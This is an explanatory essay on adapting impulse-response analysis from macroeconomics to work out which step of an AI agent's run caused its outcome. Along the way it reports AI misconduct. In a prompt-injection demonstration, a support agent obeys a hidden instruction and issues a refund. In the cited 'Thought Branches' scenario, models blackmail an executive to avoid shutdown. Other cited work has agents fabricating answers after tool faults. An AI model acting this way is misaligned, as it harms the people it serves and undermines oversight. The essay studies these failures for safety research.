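# Impulse-response analysis of AI agents: attributing outcomes to individual steps

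## What is an impulse response, and what would it show about an agent's run?

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools, such as a search engine or a company's database, reads what they return, and acts again until its task ends. One complete execution is called a run and can take dozens or hundreds of steps. The record of a failed run contains every step but doesn't identify which one caused the failure.

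Economists face a similar problem when they estimate how an unexpected rise in interest rates affected output and prices over the next two years, when many other things were also changing. They use the impulse response, which is the expected difference that one surprise event, called a shock, makes to a later quantity, calculated separately for each month after the event. For an agent, it would be the expected difference that a shock at one step makes to something later in the run, as a function of the number of steps in between, called the horizon.

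### One run, step by step

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with an instruction hidden inside it: ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, calls the refund tool, and writes a polite confirmation. (This was a demonstration with simulated tools, so no money moved.)

Number these steps $t = 1, 2, 3, 4$. Before each one the agent has a history $h_t$, which is everything it can see at that point: its standing instructions, the customer's message, and all earlier actions and results. From that history the model draws an action $a_t$, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$, for instance the details of the order. In symbols,

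$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = (h_t, a_t, o_t),$$

where $\pi$, the policy, is the model's probability distribution over possible responses. The "$\sim$" matters a good deal, because it means that the same history can lead to a different action on another draw. The outcome $Y$ is a score at the end of the run, here 1 if the agent held on to the money and 0 if it paid out.

*The Why Behind the Action* (2026) uses nearly the same notation. Other papers use smaller steps. *AgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for locating the source of agents' false answers, treats the reasoning, the action and the observation as separate steps. Below, a step is one model response, including both reasoning and action, plus the resulting observation.

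The failure in the refund case becomes visible at step 3, when the agent sends the payment. Shah calls blaming that step a category error. By then the decision to refund is already in the history, and the payment call only carries it out. Resampling step 3 would probably produce the same call, but resampling step 2 might prevent the failure.

An artificial example shows how much the effect of the visible step can differ from that of the decisive one. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, sets up a chain of four binary steps. The second step retrieves a value, 0 or 1 with equal probability. The fourth is a tool call that copies the retrieved value with probability 0.9 and reverses it otherwise. The first and third steps do nothing, and the outcome is the average of the retrieved and executed values. Suppose both values were 1 in a run, so the outcome was 1. If only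 the retrieval is redrawn and the tool call's randomness is held fixed, the tool call still copies whatever it receives. Half of the new draws give 0, which lowers the outcome to 0, so the average loss is 0.50. If only the tool call is redrawn, it reverses the value one time in ten, which lowers the outcome to 0.5. The average loss is then 0.05, a tenth of the loss from redrawing the retrieval.

Careful reading of the transcript does not reliably find the decisive step either. *FALAT* (2026) searches a transcript for dependencies between steps, and its best configuration identifies the exact step in 46.0% of algorithm-generated runs and 29.1% of hand-crafted ones.

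### Impulses and propagation

The idea of tracing a shock is about a century old. In 1927 the statistician Eugen Slutzky (now usually spelled Slutsky) took the last digits of the numbers drawn in a Soviet government lottery loan and added them up ten at a time, moving along by one digit for each new sum. The English version, *The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes* (Slutzky, 1937), plots a stretch of these sums beside an index of English business cycles from 1855 to 1877, and the two sets of waves look much alike. The waves in the sums arise because neighbouring sums share nine of their ten digits, so one high digit raises ten sums in a row. More generally, Slutzky wrote each consequence as a weighted sum of earlier causes, much as a harvest depends on many days of rain.

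In *Propagation Problems and Impulse Problems in Dynamic Economics*, Frisch (1933) split the explanation of economic cycles into an impulse problem, which concerns what hits the economy, and a propagation problem, which concerns how the economy's structure turns that shock into a movement. Frisch used the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell's example of a rocking horse struck with a club, which rocks in its own way however the club moved.

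Frisch's example was a pendulum slowed by friction and struck at irregular moments. Each blow changes the pendulum's velocity. Because the equation of motion is linear, one can imagine that the original pendulum swings on undisturbed and that each blow starts another pendulum from the resting position. The real pendulum's position is the sum of the positions of all these imaginary ones. The curve that a pendulum follows after a single blow therefore also gives the weight of a past blow in the pendulum's current position. Economists now call this curve an impulse response.

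Christopher Sims developed the statistical routine in 1980, when he introduced vector autoregressions, sets of equations that predict each of several variables from the recent past of all of them (Ramey 2016, *Macroeconomic Shocks and Their Propagation*). The part of a variable that its equation fails to predict is called an innovation, and Sims described an estimated economy by tracing its response to innovations of typical size. Jordà (2025), in *Comment*, points out that innovations in different equations tended to move together, which made it hard to interpret any one response causally. Economists have since put much of their effort into finding unpredicted changes whose effects can be interpreted causally.

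Impulse responses are now widely used in economics. Jordà counted more than 5,000 papers from 2024 that contain both "impulse responses" and "economics". In *Local Projections or VARs?*, Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and colleagues (2025) use "impulse response" and "dynamic causal effect" as synonyms. They compare the vector autoregression with its main alternative, the local projection, which fits a separate regression for each horizon.

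### The simplest example

Suppose a quantity keeps 80% of its previous value in each period and then receives a random shock:

$$y_t = 0.8\,y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t.$$

Textbooks such as *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) define an impulse response as the effect of a one-unit shock on a series at each later horizon. It is the difference between two paths that have the same starting point and the same shocks, except that one path gets an extra unit at time $t$. Subtracting one path from the other cancels everything they share. If the series carries over 0.8 of its value at each step, the difference is 1 at the moment of the shock, then 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and 0.41, and after five steps $0.8^5 = 0.33$, or about a third of the shock. *Nonlinear Forecast Error Variance Decompositions with Hermite Polynomials* (2025) makes the same comparison for several variables at once, with powers of a matrix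 in place of powers of 0.8.

Repeatedly substituting the equation into itself gives $y_t = \varepsilon_t + 0.8\,\varepsilon_{t-1} + 0.64\,\varepsilon_{t-2} + \dots$, which is Slutzky's weighted sum with the impulse response as its weights.

In this linear model, doubling the shock doubles the response, and the response doesn't depend on the starting level or on later shocks. Borovicka, Hansen and Sargent note in *Stochastic Responses* that nonlinear systems lose these properties, so the response no longer scales with the shock and is itself random. An agent is surely nonlinear, so there is no reason to expect its mistakes to fade by a fifth per step.

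The shape of the curve would still show whether an agent corrects an error or compounds it. Suppose a coding agent edits the wrong file at step 10, and the later quantity is the number of failing tests. If the agent notices the error at step 12 and undoes it, the response rises and then returns to zero. If it makes twenty more edits that depend on the error, the response grows. Two runs with the same error at the same step can differ in this way, and a success rate would not reveal the difference.

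### The general form

A definition that works for agents cannot assume linearity. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2025), in *Dynamic Causal Effects in a Nonlinear World*, start from

$$Y_{t+h} = \psi_h(X_t, U).$$

Here $X_t$ is the shock, $U$ is everything else that affects the outcome, whether it comes before, during or after time $t$, and $\psi_h$ is an unknown function with no restriction on its form. (A bare $h$ is the horizon; $h_t$, with its subscript, remains the history.) They then average over $U$ and compare two values of the shock:

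$$\Psi_h(x) = E[\psi_h(x, U)], \qquad \text{response} = \Psi_h(x_1) - \Psi_h(x_0).$$

In the refund run, $x_1$ could be the decision to refund and $x_0$ a decision to ask a supervisor.

The formula assumes that $X_t$ is independent of $U$. This assumption fails if, for example, an agent consults the manual mainly when a task is hard. Consulting the manual can then be correlated with failure even if it helps every time, because the task's difficulty, which is part of $U$, makes both more likely.

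The averaging is needed because the rest of the run depends partly on chance, even at the very end. In an experiment in *Divergent Paths* (2026), agents questioned and tested simulated patients and then gave a diagnosis. The experiment resampled each model's final diagnosis from the same evidence, 2,000 times in total, on cases that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. On a substantial minority of runs, the weaker models' diagnosis was about as likely to be wrong as right. A single pair of continuations, one with the change and one without, could therefore differ by chance alone.

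Theoretical economists sometimes avoid the averaging by starting a model economy at its steady state, applying a single shock, and setting all other shocks to zero. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller reject this version because nothing in real data corresponds to it. An agent's run has no steady state to start from either.

The correspondence between the two settings is as follows.

| Element | In an economy | In an agent's run |
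|---|---|---|
| Period $t$ | A month or quarter | A step |
| Shock $X_t$ | A surprise change in the interest rate | The part of a step that the history did not predict, or a change an experimenter makes there |
| Everything else $U$ | Past data and all other shocks | The task, the history, the state of files and databases, and all other random draws |
| Propagation $\psi_h$ | Households, firms and banks reacting | The model and its tools carrying on from the altered history |
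| Later quantity $Y_{t+h}$ | Output or prices | Tests passed so far, or final success or failure |
| Horizon $h$ | Months since the shock | Steps since the shock |

### Many runs or one

A step's effect can mean two things. It can be an average over many runs, such as how much it generally helps when a support agent checks the refund policy before acting. Economists usually work with this kind of average, in which $U$ ranges over all sorts of tasks and histories. A step's effect can also mean how much one decision contributed to the outcome of a single run that has already happened. In that case, the history up to that decision is fixed, and only what could have followed it varies.

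For the second quantity, suppose that 60 of 100 continuations from just before step 2 of the refund run end without a payment, but only 5 of 100 from just after it do, so the decision at step 2 lowered the expected outcome by 0.55. Mahale insists that such an effect is always measured against a run that took place, and that this distinguishes it from ordinary sensitivity analysis.

A step's average effect can easily differ from its contribution to a particular run. Checking the policy may prevent a fair number of bad refunds overall but have done nothing in one run because the agent read the policy and ignored it. Someone deciding what to change in the agent mostly wants the average, while someone investigating an incident wants the contribution.

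An impulse response doesn't quite measure the effect of redesigning the agent. Borovicka and colleagues warn that impulse responses are hard to relate to the effects of a hypothetical policy change, and this seems true for agents too. An agent that checks the policy when it sees a reason to is a different system from one required to check it every time, so a benefit measured in the first may not appear in the second.

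The single-run question is also hard because changing any one of several steps may have been enough to change the result. AgentHallu tests a step by replacing it with a correct version and letting the rest of the run play out. When more than one step contains an error, the benchmark treats the earliest as the primary source. This is a reasonable convention, but the replays themselves don't single out the first error.

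### Where the analogy holds, and where it strains

The best reason to borrow the method is that researchers can rerun an agent from the same point, which they cannot do with an economy. When a central bank raises rates, nobody sees how the following year would have gone if it had not. Jordà's account of the estimation problem centers on the average outcome without the change, which economists have to reconstruct from other periods. With an agent, a researcher can use Shah's software to restore the history and the environment as they stood before step 2, change the step, let the agent continue, and repeat this a hundred times.

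Hosted models do not always give the same output for the same input, even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. Shah also leaves out real tools with side effects, because restoring a transcript cannot reverse a refund that has already gone out. Even with these limits, agent researchers can run an experiment that macroeconomists cannot, and most of the ingenuity in macroeconomics goes into making up for that.

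Researchers studying agents also know more than economists do about what was predictable. Economists have to guess what households and firms expected. An agent's history is saved as text, and researchers can sample again from the model that chose the action to see what else it might have done.

The analogy is weaker for the size of the shock. A textbook impulse response shows the effect of a one-unit shock, such as a change of one percentage point in an interest rate, but no unit measures the difference between "issue the refund" and "ask a supervisor". A claim about a step's effect therefore has to name the alternative it is compared with, or use the model's average behaviour at that point as the baseline.

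A shock can also change when a run ends. A bad step may end the run at once or add thirty steps of repair, so one continuation may reach the tenth step after the shock when the other has already ended. Shah and Mahale both avoid this problem by looking only at the final outcome, but this doesn't show how the effect changes over the steps in between.

An agent's run may also lack stationarity, the property that the same rules hold at every step. The 0.8 in the simple model never changes, but a slip at step 3 of a run follows a different history and leaves more time for recovery than the same slip at step 80. The simple model also retains only its latest value, whereas an agent's history can hold an early mistake word for word. That mistake might have no effect for forty steps and then matter when the agent returns to it.

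No existing field has a single method that does all this. The definitions come from macroeconomics, the vocabulary of interventions from causal inference, and the replay technique from software debugging. A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no paper that applies the full set of econometric tools to agent runs.

Some papers use mathematics close to impulse-response analysis. *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) models a network of agents as linked autoregressive processes, in which one agent's response enters another's context and can spread errors. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) describes a model's internal states, sentence by sentence, as drift with random noise, though it covers reasoning rather than tool use.

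Shah and Mahale come closest in substance, but they use the terms of causal inference. Their evidence is still thin on the most important points. Both tested their estimators on small artificial models with known answers built in. Mahale also published a full plan for an experiment on a live system, but had no such system to run it on.

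## Which changes to a step count as a shock?

Most of an action follows from the history before it, so the decision to refund may not be much of a shock, even though it is the obvious candidate in the refund run. If the model would decide to refund in 95 of 100 draws from the same history, the decision is hardly a surprise, and the cause of the 95% lies earlier in that history. Economists treat a central bank's rate changes the same way. When the bank raises rates because inflation has risen, most of the increase is a response, and only the unpredicted remainder is a shock.

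Ramey's definition, which Alloza, Gonzalo and Sanz (2024), in *Dynamic Effects of Persistent Shocks*, adopt, has three conditions. A shock must be unrelated to the current and past values of the system's other variables, uncorrelated with other shocks, and unanticipated. To find the part of an agent's action that meets them, write the action as

$$a_t = g(h_t, \varepsilon_t),$$

where $g$ stands for the model with its sampling procedure and $\varepsilon_t$ for the random numbers that pick one response from the model's distribution. The shock is $\varepsilon_t$. For a yes-or-no action with probability $p_t$ given the history, the surprise is $a_t - p_t$. At $p_t = 0.95$, a refund is a surprise of 0.05 and holding back is a surprise of −0.95, so the same action can be a large shock in one run and almost none in another.

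The random numbers do not depend on the history, so the draw meets the conditions by construction. Economists rarely have this advantage, so they search the minutes of central bank meetings for rate changes that the state of the economy doesn't explain, or measure how markets move around an announcement. They then have to argue that what they found was unpredictable.

The advantage applies only to the draw at a single step, not to everything an agent does in a run. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) notes that the same model can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, and traces many failures to unlucky draws that led the agent away from the tools successful runs tend to use. Its causal claim still needs an exogeneity assumption, because an agent's choice of tools over a whole run also depends on what those tools returned. At temperature zero, the sampler adds no randomness, so a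 researcher has to introduce the change.

### What each change is compared with

Shah's software offers five ways to change a recorded run, and the environment sometimes supplies a sixth. Each implies its own comparison.

| Change | What happens at the step | The comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Resample the step | The model draws again from the same history | The step the agent took against its average behaviour there |
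| Force an action | The experimenter inserts a chosen action | The chosen action against the original one, replayed |
| Replace an observation | The agent's action stays but the tool's result changes | The new result against the original result |
| Edit the history | The experimenter alters or removes something earlier | The edited history against the same history unedited |
| Swap the model | Another model takes over from this step on | The new model against the old one continuing, or against the new one working from the start |
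| Natural accident | A tool fails at random | The failed call against the same call succeeding |

Shah calls resampling the null intervention because it changes only the random draw. Suppose a model refunds 95% of the time, which always loses the money, and otherwise asks a supervisor, which always saves it. If saving the money scores 1 and losing it scores 0, a refund lowers the expected outcome by 0.05 compared with the model's average behaviour and by 1 compared with asking a supervisor. Both figures are correct, and "the effect of the refund" could mean either.

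A forced action needs a control that goes through the same procedure. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, had language models read a failed run in a simulated back office and propose one replacement action at one step. The score is the difference between two success rates,

$$\bar Y_{\text{replacement}} - \bar Y_{\text{original}},$$

each averaged over five continuations. The second rate comes from a placebo, in which the agent's own action goes back in and the agent carries on afresh. Without it, the proposer would get credit for runs that the agent would have rescued on a second try anyway. The best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo. Canale and Soulis also stripped free text, such as a stated reason for a refund, from the replacement actions. Otherwise a proposer could have smuggled in a plan for the rest of the run, and the shock would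 have been much more than one action.

*CausalFlow* (2026) instead has a language model write several corrections of a step and counts the step as responsible if at least one of them turns failure into success. This shows whether a different choice at that step could have made the run succeed, but not how much the agent's choice reduced the chance of success on average. When continuations are random, a step can also meet this criterion by luck. If an agent recovers by chance in one rerun out of ten, five useless corrections will produce at least one success 41% of the time ($1 - 0.9^5$).

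When the change is to an observation, both the old and the new content matter. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one of the ten documents that a search returned, then replays the run from there, so the effect can be attributed to that document. "A tool failure" is a much vaguer description, because agents respond differently to different faults. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, injected nine kinds of fault into the tools of four agents. When a tool returned a cut-off but plausible result, the agents asserted a wrong answer in 38.3% of runs. When the system denied permission, they did so in only 15.3%, and in 78.1% they gave no answer or reported that the data was unavailable.

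Even measuring whether agents notice a fault requires a baseline. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials and a plausible wrong value as a problem in 58.8%. But they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials in which nothing was wrong, so the wrong value itself accounts for only about 32 percentage points of the 58.8%.

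The effect of an edit to the history should be measured against reruns without the edit, because comparing it with the recorded outcome can inflate the effect. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took conversations in which a model received its instructions piece by piece and did worse than when it received them all at once. They replaced one of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model write its later replies again. Across 237 conversations, the average gain over the recorded score was 0.148 on a scale from 0 to 1. But on the pass-or-fail tasks, all of these conversations had originally failed, so a rerun could only equal or beat the recorded score. For 40 conversations with one model, Li and colleagues also reran the later replies without any edit. Compared with those reruns, which isolate the effect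 of the edit, the average gain was 0.085, and of 219 edits, 57 helped, 35 hurt and 127 made no difference. The two averages come from different sets of conversations, so the difference between them doesn't measure the bias exactly.

A model swap can have a positive or negative effect depending on what it is compared with. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) had a cheap model start on real software issues, then handed its unfinished work to a stronger one. For their pair of Claude models, the cheap model alone solved 60.7% of the issues, the strong model alone 79.2%, and the handoff 69.2%. The handoff therefore scored 8.5 points higher than the cheap model alone and 10 points lower than the strong model alone. It also cost more than twice as much as the strong model alone.

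Only some natural accidents can serve as experiments. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) lists test environments in which tools fail without an experimenter's intervention. In Gaia2, every tool has a set probability of failing at random, and such a failure is a shock to the call it hits. MCP-Atlas runs on live servers that enforce real rate limits. A struggling agent probably makes more calls and reaches the limit sooner, so hitting a rate limit can be a result of the agent's trouble as well as a cause of it. Random failures present the same problem if one compares whole runs, since runs with more calls have more failures. The comparison should instead be between a failed call and a successful call made from the same history.

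### What belongs to one step

Agents usually write out their reasoning before they act. Suppose the reasoning ends with "I will issue the refund", and a researcher keeps that text in the history and redraws only the action. Nearly every draw will be a refund, so the measured effect will be close to zero, even if the agent could easily have decided otherwise just before it wrote that sentence.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a model decides whether to interview a job applicant. When the model's reasoning contains the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no", its answer is no 99% of the time. Yet the sentence has a minuscule causal effect on the answer, because the earlier reasoning had already determined it.

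Forcing a different action while keeping the old reasoning is no better, because the history would then contain an argument for a refund followed by a message to a supervisor. The agent's next step would respond to that contradiction as well as to the message. So when the reasoning stays in the history, reasoning and action have to count as one step, and the researcher should redraw or replace them together. If the system discards the reasoning after each step, the history contains only the action, so a forced action leaves no visible contradiction, but a fair redraw still has to include new reasoning.

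A shock can also change a smaller unit, such as a single reasoning step, but an impulse response has to let the later text change in response. Experiments that keep the later text fixed can answer a different question. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports experiments that deleted or replaced one reasoning step at a time and kept all the others, including the later ones. In the vast majority of cases, this made no meaningful difference. This is expected if later steps repeat or build on the original, because its influence remains in them.

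### On-policy and off-policy changes

Macar and colleagues call a change on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced the new text from what came before it, and off-policy if it would not have. Resampling is on-policy automatically. A handwritten sentence is usually off-policy, and so is a sentence copied from another model or another context. *Project Ariadne* (2026) goes off-policy by design: it replaces a thought with one written to contradict the original reasoning, in order to test whether the agent's answer really depends on its stated reasons. This is a legitimate experiment, but it shows how the agent responds to a thought it might never have had. (For an observation, the corresponding test is whether the tool could have returned it, since the model doesn't write the observations.)

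*Thought Branches* compares the two kinds of change. It uses a fictional scenario in which an AI model named Alex handles a company's email. Alex learns that an executive is having an affair and will have Alex wiped at five o'clock. Some models respond by blackmailing the executive. Macar and colleagues collected 20 reasoning traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models (two Qwen models, a Llama-based model from Nvidia, and DeepSeek-R1). They then had the same model regenerate the rest of each trace 100 times from each sentence. Another language model sorted the responses into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

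They also inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt, an ethical concern, or a wish to pause. The off-policy insertions were handwritten, taken from another model, or taken from the same model in a different context. For the on-policy insertions, they sampled many possible next sentences from the model at that point and kept those with the intended meaning.

Most off-policy insertions changed the blackmail rate very little. On-policy insertions had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail. The same pattern appeared in a second scenario, about whistleblowing, and with insertions at random positions.

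The text right around each insertion shows a smaller gap. In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored 11.4% of the on-policy insertions and 24.5% to 27.6% of the off-policy ones. But on-policy insertions changed the model's plan only slightly more often, in 67.4% of cases compared with 62.0% to 64.7% for off-policy ones. Some of the on-policy advantage could also come from sentences that were more specific and more relevant to the text before them. One of the handwritten insertions is "Actually, I'm not sure about this", whereas one of the resampled ones, "However, that's speculative", rejects a specific idea in the preceding sentence.

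The result does not hold on mathematics problems, where the model ignored 32.3% of the on-policy insertions and only 9.2% of the handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. An off-policy change can therefore understate the importance of a step, but no fixed adjustment would correct for this.

Swapping the model is another off-policy change, because the new model continues from a history it did not write. In experiments by Ganz and colleagues, a strong GPT model that took over from a cheap one recovered 36% of the quality gap between the two when it received the full history, and 84% when it received only the edited files. When the cheap model took over from the strong one, removing the history lowered the share from 79% to 53%. The effect of the history evidently depends on the quality of the earlier work as well as on which model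 wrote it, and a swap changes both at once.

### Content that comes back

Removing a sentence doesn't necessarily remove its idea. If the sentence "Kyle is vulnerable because of the affair" is removed, the model may well write something similar three sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore measure resilience, the number of times one has to intervene before an idea stops reappearing. They resample the trace from the sentence onward and find the closest match in the new text. If the match is close enough, they resample again from that match, and they count the rounds until no close match appears.

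Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the least resilient in all four models and disappeared after about one to four rounds.

To measure a sentence's effect on the decision, the study compares two distributions over the six kinds of response:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{KL}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\big\|\;p(A)\,\big].$$

Here $A$ is the response when the original sentence $S_i$ stays, $A'$ is the response after resampling, and $T_i \not\approx S_i$ means that the new sentence $T_i$ differs in meaning from $S_i$. $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$, which is zero when the distributions $P$ and $Q$ are identical and grows as they become more different. A stricter version, called importance++, keeps only the continuations in which neither $T_i$ nor any later sentence is similar to $S_i$.

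On the first measure, all types of sentence looked about equally important. On the stricter one, sentences that made plans stood out, while those about self-preservation scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. For a yes-or-no outcome with an even split, a divergence that small would correspond to a shift of roughly two to four percentage points. Inserting self-preservation sentences, on-policy or off-policy, also had almost no effect on the blackmail rate. Macar and colleagues conclude that these sentences are more likely rationalizations than causes of the decision.

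The divergence has three drawbacks as a measure of a step's effect. First, it has no sign. A change in the blackmail rate from 50% to 54% scores the same as a change from 50% to 46%, so a high score doesn't show whether the sentence made blackmail more or less likely. Second, its scale depends on the starting point. A rise of two percentage points scores about 0.0008 from 50% but 0.005 from 95%. Third, it can never be negative, so chance differences between two samples push it upward and don't cancel out in an average.

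A plain difference avoids these problems when the outcome has only two values, and the study uses one in its experiment on job applicants. It measures a sentence's effect as the probability of a "yes" just after the sentence minus the probability just before it. For one résumé, a sentence noting that the applicant was bilingual lowered the chance of an interview by 5.9 percentage points. For another, a reminder that the question was only whether to interview raised it by 7.5 points. This measure is the change in step value (the expected outcome over all continuations from a given point), applied to sentences instead of whole steps.

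Another weakness of the stricter measure is that it selects continuations by what happened after the change. A continuation in which no plan for blackmail reappears is naturally less likely to end in blackmail, so planning sentences may score high partly because of this selection. The result for self-preservation is more reliable, since the outcome barely changed even when such sentences were completely absent. But it comes from one scenario and from traces that had all ended in blackmail. It is also limited to what the models wrote, so it doesn't cover a motive that never appears in the text, as Macar and colleagues acknowledge.

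### One-time and sustained changes

The ordinary importance measure captures the effect of changing a sentence once and letting the idea return, while the stricter one approximates the effect of maintaining the change at every later sentence. For an agent, the first corresponds to deleting a mistaken belief from one step, and the second to deleting it each time the agent writes it down again. If deleting the belief once has little effect but deleting it repeatedly has a large effect, then the belief mattered but the agent kept restoring it.

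Economists have found a version of this problem in their data. Alloza and colleagues tested eight published series of shocks, on subjects from tax changes to oil discoveries, and found that in seven of them one period's shock helps predict later ones, though the evidence is weaker for one of the seven. Military spending is a natural example because announcements cluster around wars.

When shocks carry over from one period to the next, two standard estimators measure different things. Suppose the outcome depends only on the current shock, $y_t = x_t + u_t$, and half of each shock carries over to the next period, $x_t = 0.5\,x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$. A local projection regresses the next period's outcome on the current shock. It gives an estimated response of 0.5, which includes the effect of the carryover. A distributed lag model regresses the outcome on the current and past shocks together.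 At the same horizon, the estimated response is zero, because the regression holds the next period's shock fixed.

Both estimates are valid. The local projection estimates what usually follows a shock of this kind, while the distributed lag model estimates what would follow if no further shock came. To estimate the latter with a local projection, a researcher has to add the later shocks to the regression; adding earlier ones does not help. When Alloza and colleagues did this for a well-known study of US defence spending, the estimated responses after two years were about 40% smaller.

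The random numbers an agent's sampler draws are independent from one step to the next, but tool faults are often correlated across steps. In the experiments of Kaynar and colleagues, some faults were transient, with a 50% chance that a retry would succeed, and others persisted however often the agent tried. A database that is locked at step 10 but opens on the next call is therefore a different shock from one that stays locked for the rest of the run. Even permanent faults differed widely in their effects. Agents reached the correct answer in 58.6% of runs with a missing file and 6.6% with a denied permission.

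An agent can also repeat its own error. *Same Error, Different Recovery* cites an experiment with small language models in which having a failed call in the history raised the probability of repeating that call from 0.06 to 0.54. These repetitions are part of how the original error propagates, so an estimate of its total effect should include them. Holding the number of repetitions at zero would measure only the effect of making the error once.

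The distributed lag model in econometrics holds later shocks fixed in both of the paths it compares. In *Thought Branches*, importance++ instead keeps an idea out of one set of continuations and lets the other set run freely. It therefore measures the effect of suppressing the idea throughout, rather than the effect of its first appearance alone.

### The Lucas critique

Economists have worried for fifty years that a sufficiently unusual intervention changes the behaviour they are trying to measure. The classic statement is Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), which argues that people's decisions depend on the policy they expect. Wages and prices rise faster at the peak of a boom, and some had inferred that permanent inflation would bring a permanent boom. But once inflation is permanent, workers and firms build it into their wages and prices, and the old relationship no longer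 holds.

*How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (2020) points out that, for Lucas, a policy was a change in the rule that a government follows, not a single surprise. One unexpected rate increase gives people little reason to revise their view of the central bank, so past responses remain a fair guide. But *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) explains that people would notice a long series of surprises in the same direction and adjust, after which responses estimated from earlier data would no longer apply. The usual defence, which the paper credits to Leeper and Zha, is that some interventions are so modest that the public would take a long time to notice them.

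According to *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024), a sequence of shocks can stand in for a new policy rule provided that policy affects people only through the path they expect it to take. This condition specifies when the estimates are valid, but it doesn't refute the Lucas critique.

An on-policy change to an agent's step is modest in Leeper and Zha's sense, because the agent could have produced the resulting history itself. An off-policy change may not be modest, and there is some evidence that models can recognize text they didn't write. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text into models' own turns to argue against preferences the models had expressed consistently, such as a preference for indie games over blockbusters. When asked whether the text was its own,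 Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and none of the text it had written.

A bigger problem for replay experiments is that models often returned to their usual preference without identifying the insertion. When Wang and colleagues put the foreign text into the reasoning, Opus 4.5 went back to its original answer in 48.6% of cases. Models that were only told to continue a conversation almost never remarked on a replaced turn. An agent's silence is therefore poor evidence that it has taken an edit as its own. Going back to the old answer doesn't prove that it noticed the edit either, since an agent may also correct an unlucky sample of its own. An unfamiliar style mainly made models more likely to identify an insertion, while a conflict with their preferences made them more likely to resist it, so rewriting an edit in the agent's own style would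 solve only part of the problem.

The analogy with Lucas is imperfect because the people in his argument change their decision rules. A model with fixed weights keeps the same policy $\pi$ throughout a run, and an off-policy edit only shows how that policy behaves on a history it would seldom reach. Retraining or redesigning the agent is a closer parallel because it changes $\pi$.

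## When does a difference between two continuations measure the step's effect?

Suppose a researcher restores the refund run to the moment before step 2 and continues it twice. In one continuation the agent decides to refund, as it originally did, and in the other it asks a supervisor. If the researcher treats these as the two arms of an experiment and repeats it many times, the difference in average outcome is the effect of the decision only if nothing else differs systematically between the arms. Econometricians use the term "identification assumptions" for the conditions that guarantee this. If one of them fails, the estimate is biased, and running more continuations makes it more precise without removing the bias.

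Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of methods for crediting an outcome to parts of a run, defines the quantity that such an experiment should estimate. In slightly simplified notation, it is

$$\Delta(q;\rho)=E\big[\,Y(a)-Y(a')\;\big|\;\text{same } z,\;\; a'\sim q,\;\; \rho\,\big].$$

Here $z$ is the complete state just before the step, $a$ is the action the agent took, and $a'$ is an alternative drawn from a distribution $q$ that the researcher has to state. The protocol $\rho$ specifies which model continues the run, how many steps remain, how the grader scores the result, and where the random draws come from. A different $q$ or $\rho$ defines a different quantity.

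### What the two arms must share

Both continuations have to start from the same state, which includes much more than the transcript. *BunshinRL* (Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that copies an agent's entire running workspace, which may include a browser, desktop applications and background services. The paper notes that copying only the files misses whatever the applications hold in memory. Restarting everything and repeating the earlier tool calls may not recreate the same state, because timing, background activity or a remote server's reply may differ the second time. The model also has its own state, and *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) found that feeding the text back in is not quite the same as resuming from that state.

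Suppose an agent has filled in half of a web form when the researcher copies its files, and the form is empty in the copy. If one arm is the original run and the other starts from the copy, the measured difference includes the effect of filling in the form again. If both arms start from the copy, the comparison is fair, but it applies to a state that the agent was never in.

A restoration can also fail without any error message. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tried to restore AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, by copying its database files back. The program kept using the databases already in memory instead of the restored files. They noticed only because they had added a check that compared the restored contents with the saved ones.

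The second assumption is that the alternative action is possible in that state and means the same thing each time. "Ask a supervisor" is not one action if the message reaches a staffed desk in some copies and an empty queue in others. If the result is meant to describe the agent's decision, the alternative should also be one the agent could have chosen with what it knew. In *CausalFlow*, the language model that proposes corrections to a step receives feedback about the eventual failure, so it might insert the right order number before the agent could have looked it up. The resulting improvement is real, but it measures the value of hindsight at that step. Off-policy alternatives can instead understate a step's importance, as in the experiments of Macar and colleagues.

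Third, the rest of the run has to follow the same rules in both arms. This condition is easy to violate when one arm is an old recording and the other is a new replay. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment that kept the model, the surrounding software and the tasks the same on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with unlimited computing resources than under the strictest limits. Anthropic's engineers also had the impression that success rates varied with the time of day, but they didn't measure this formally.

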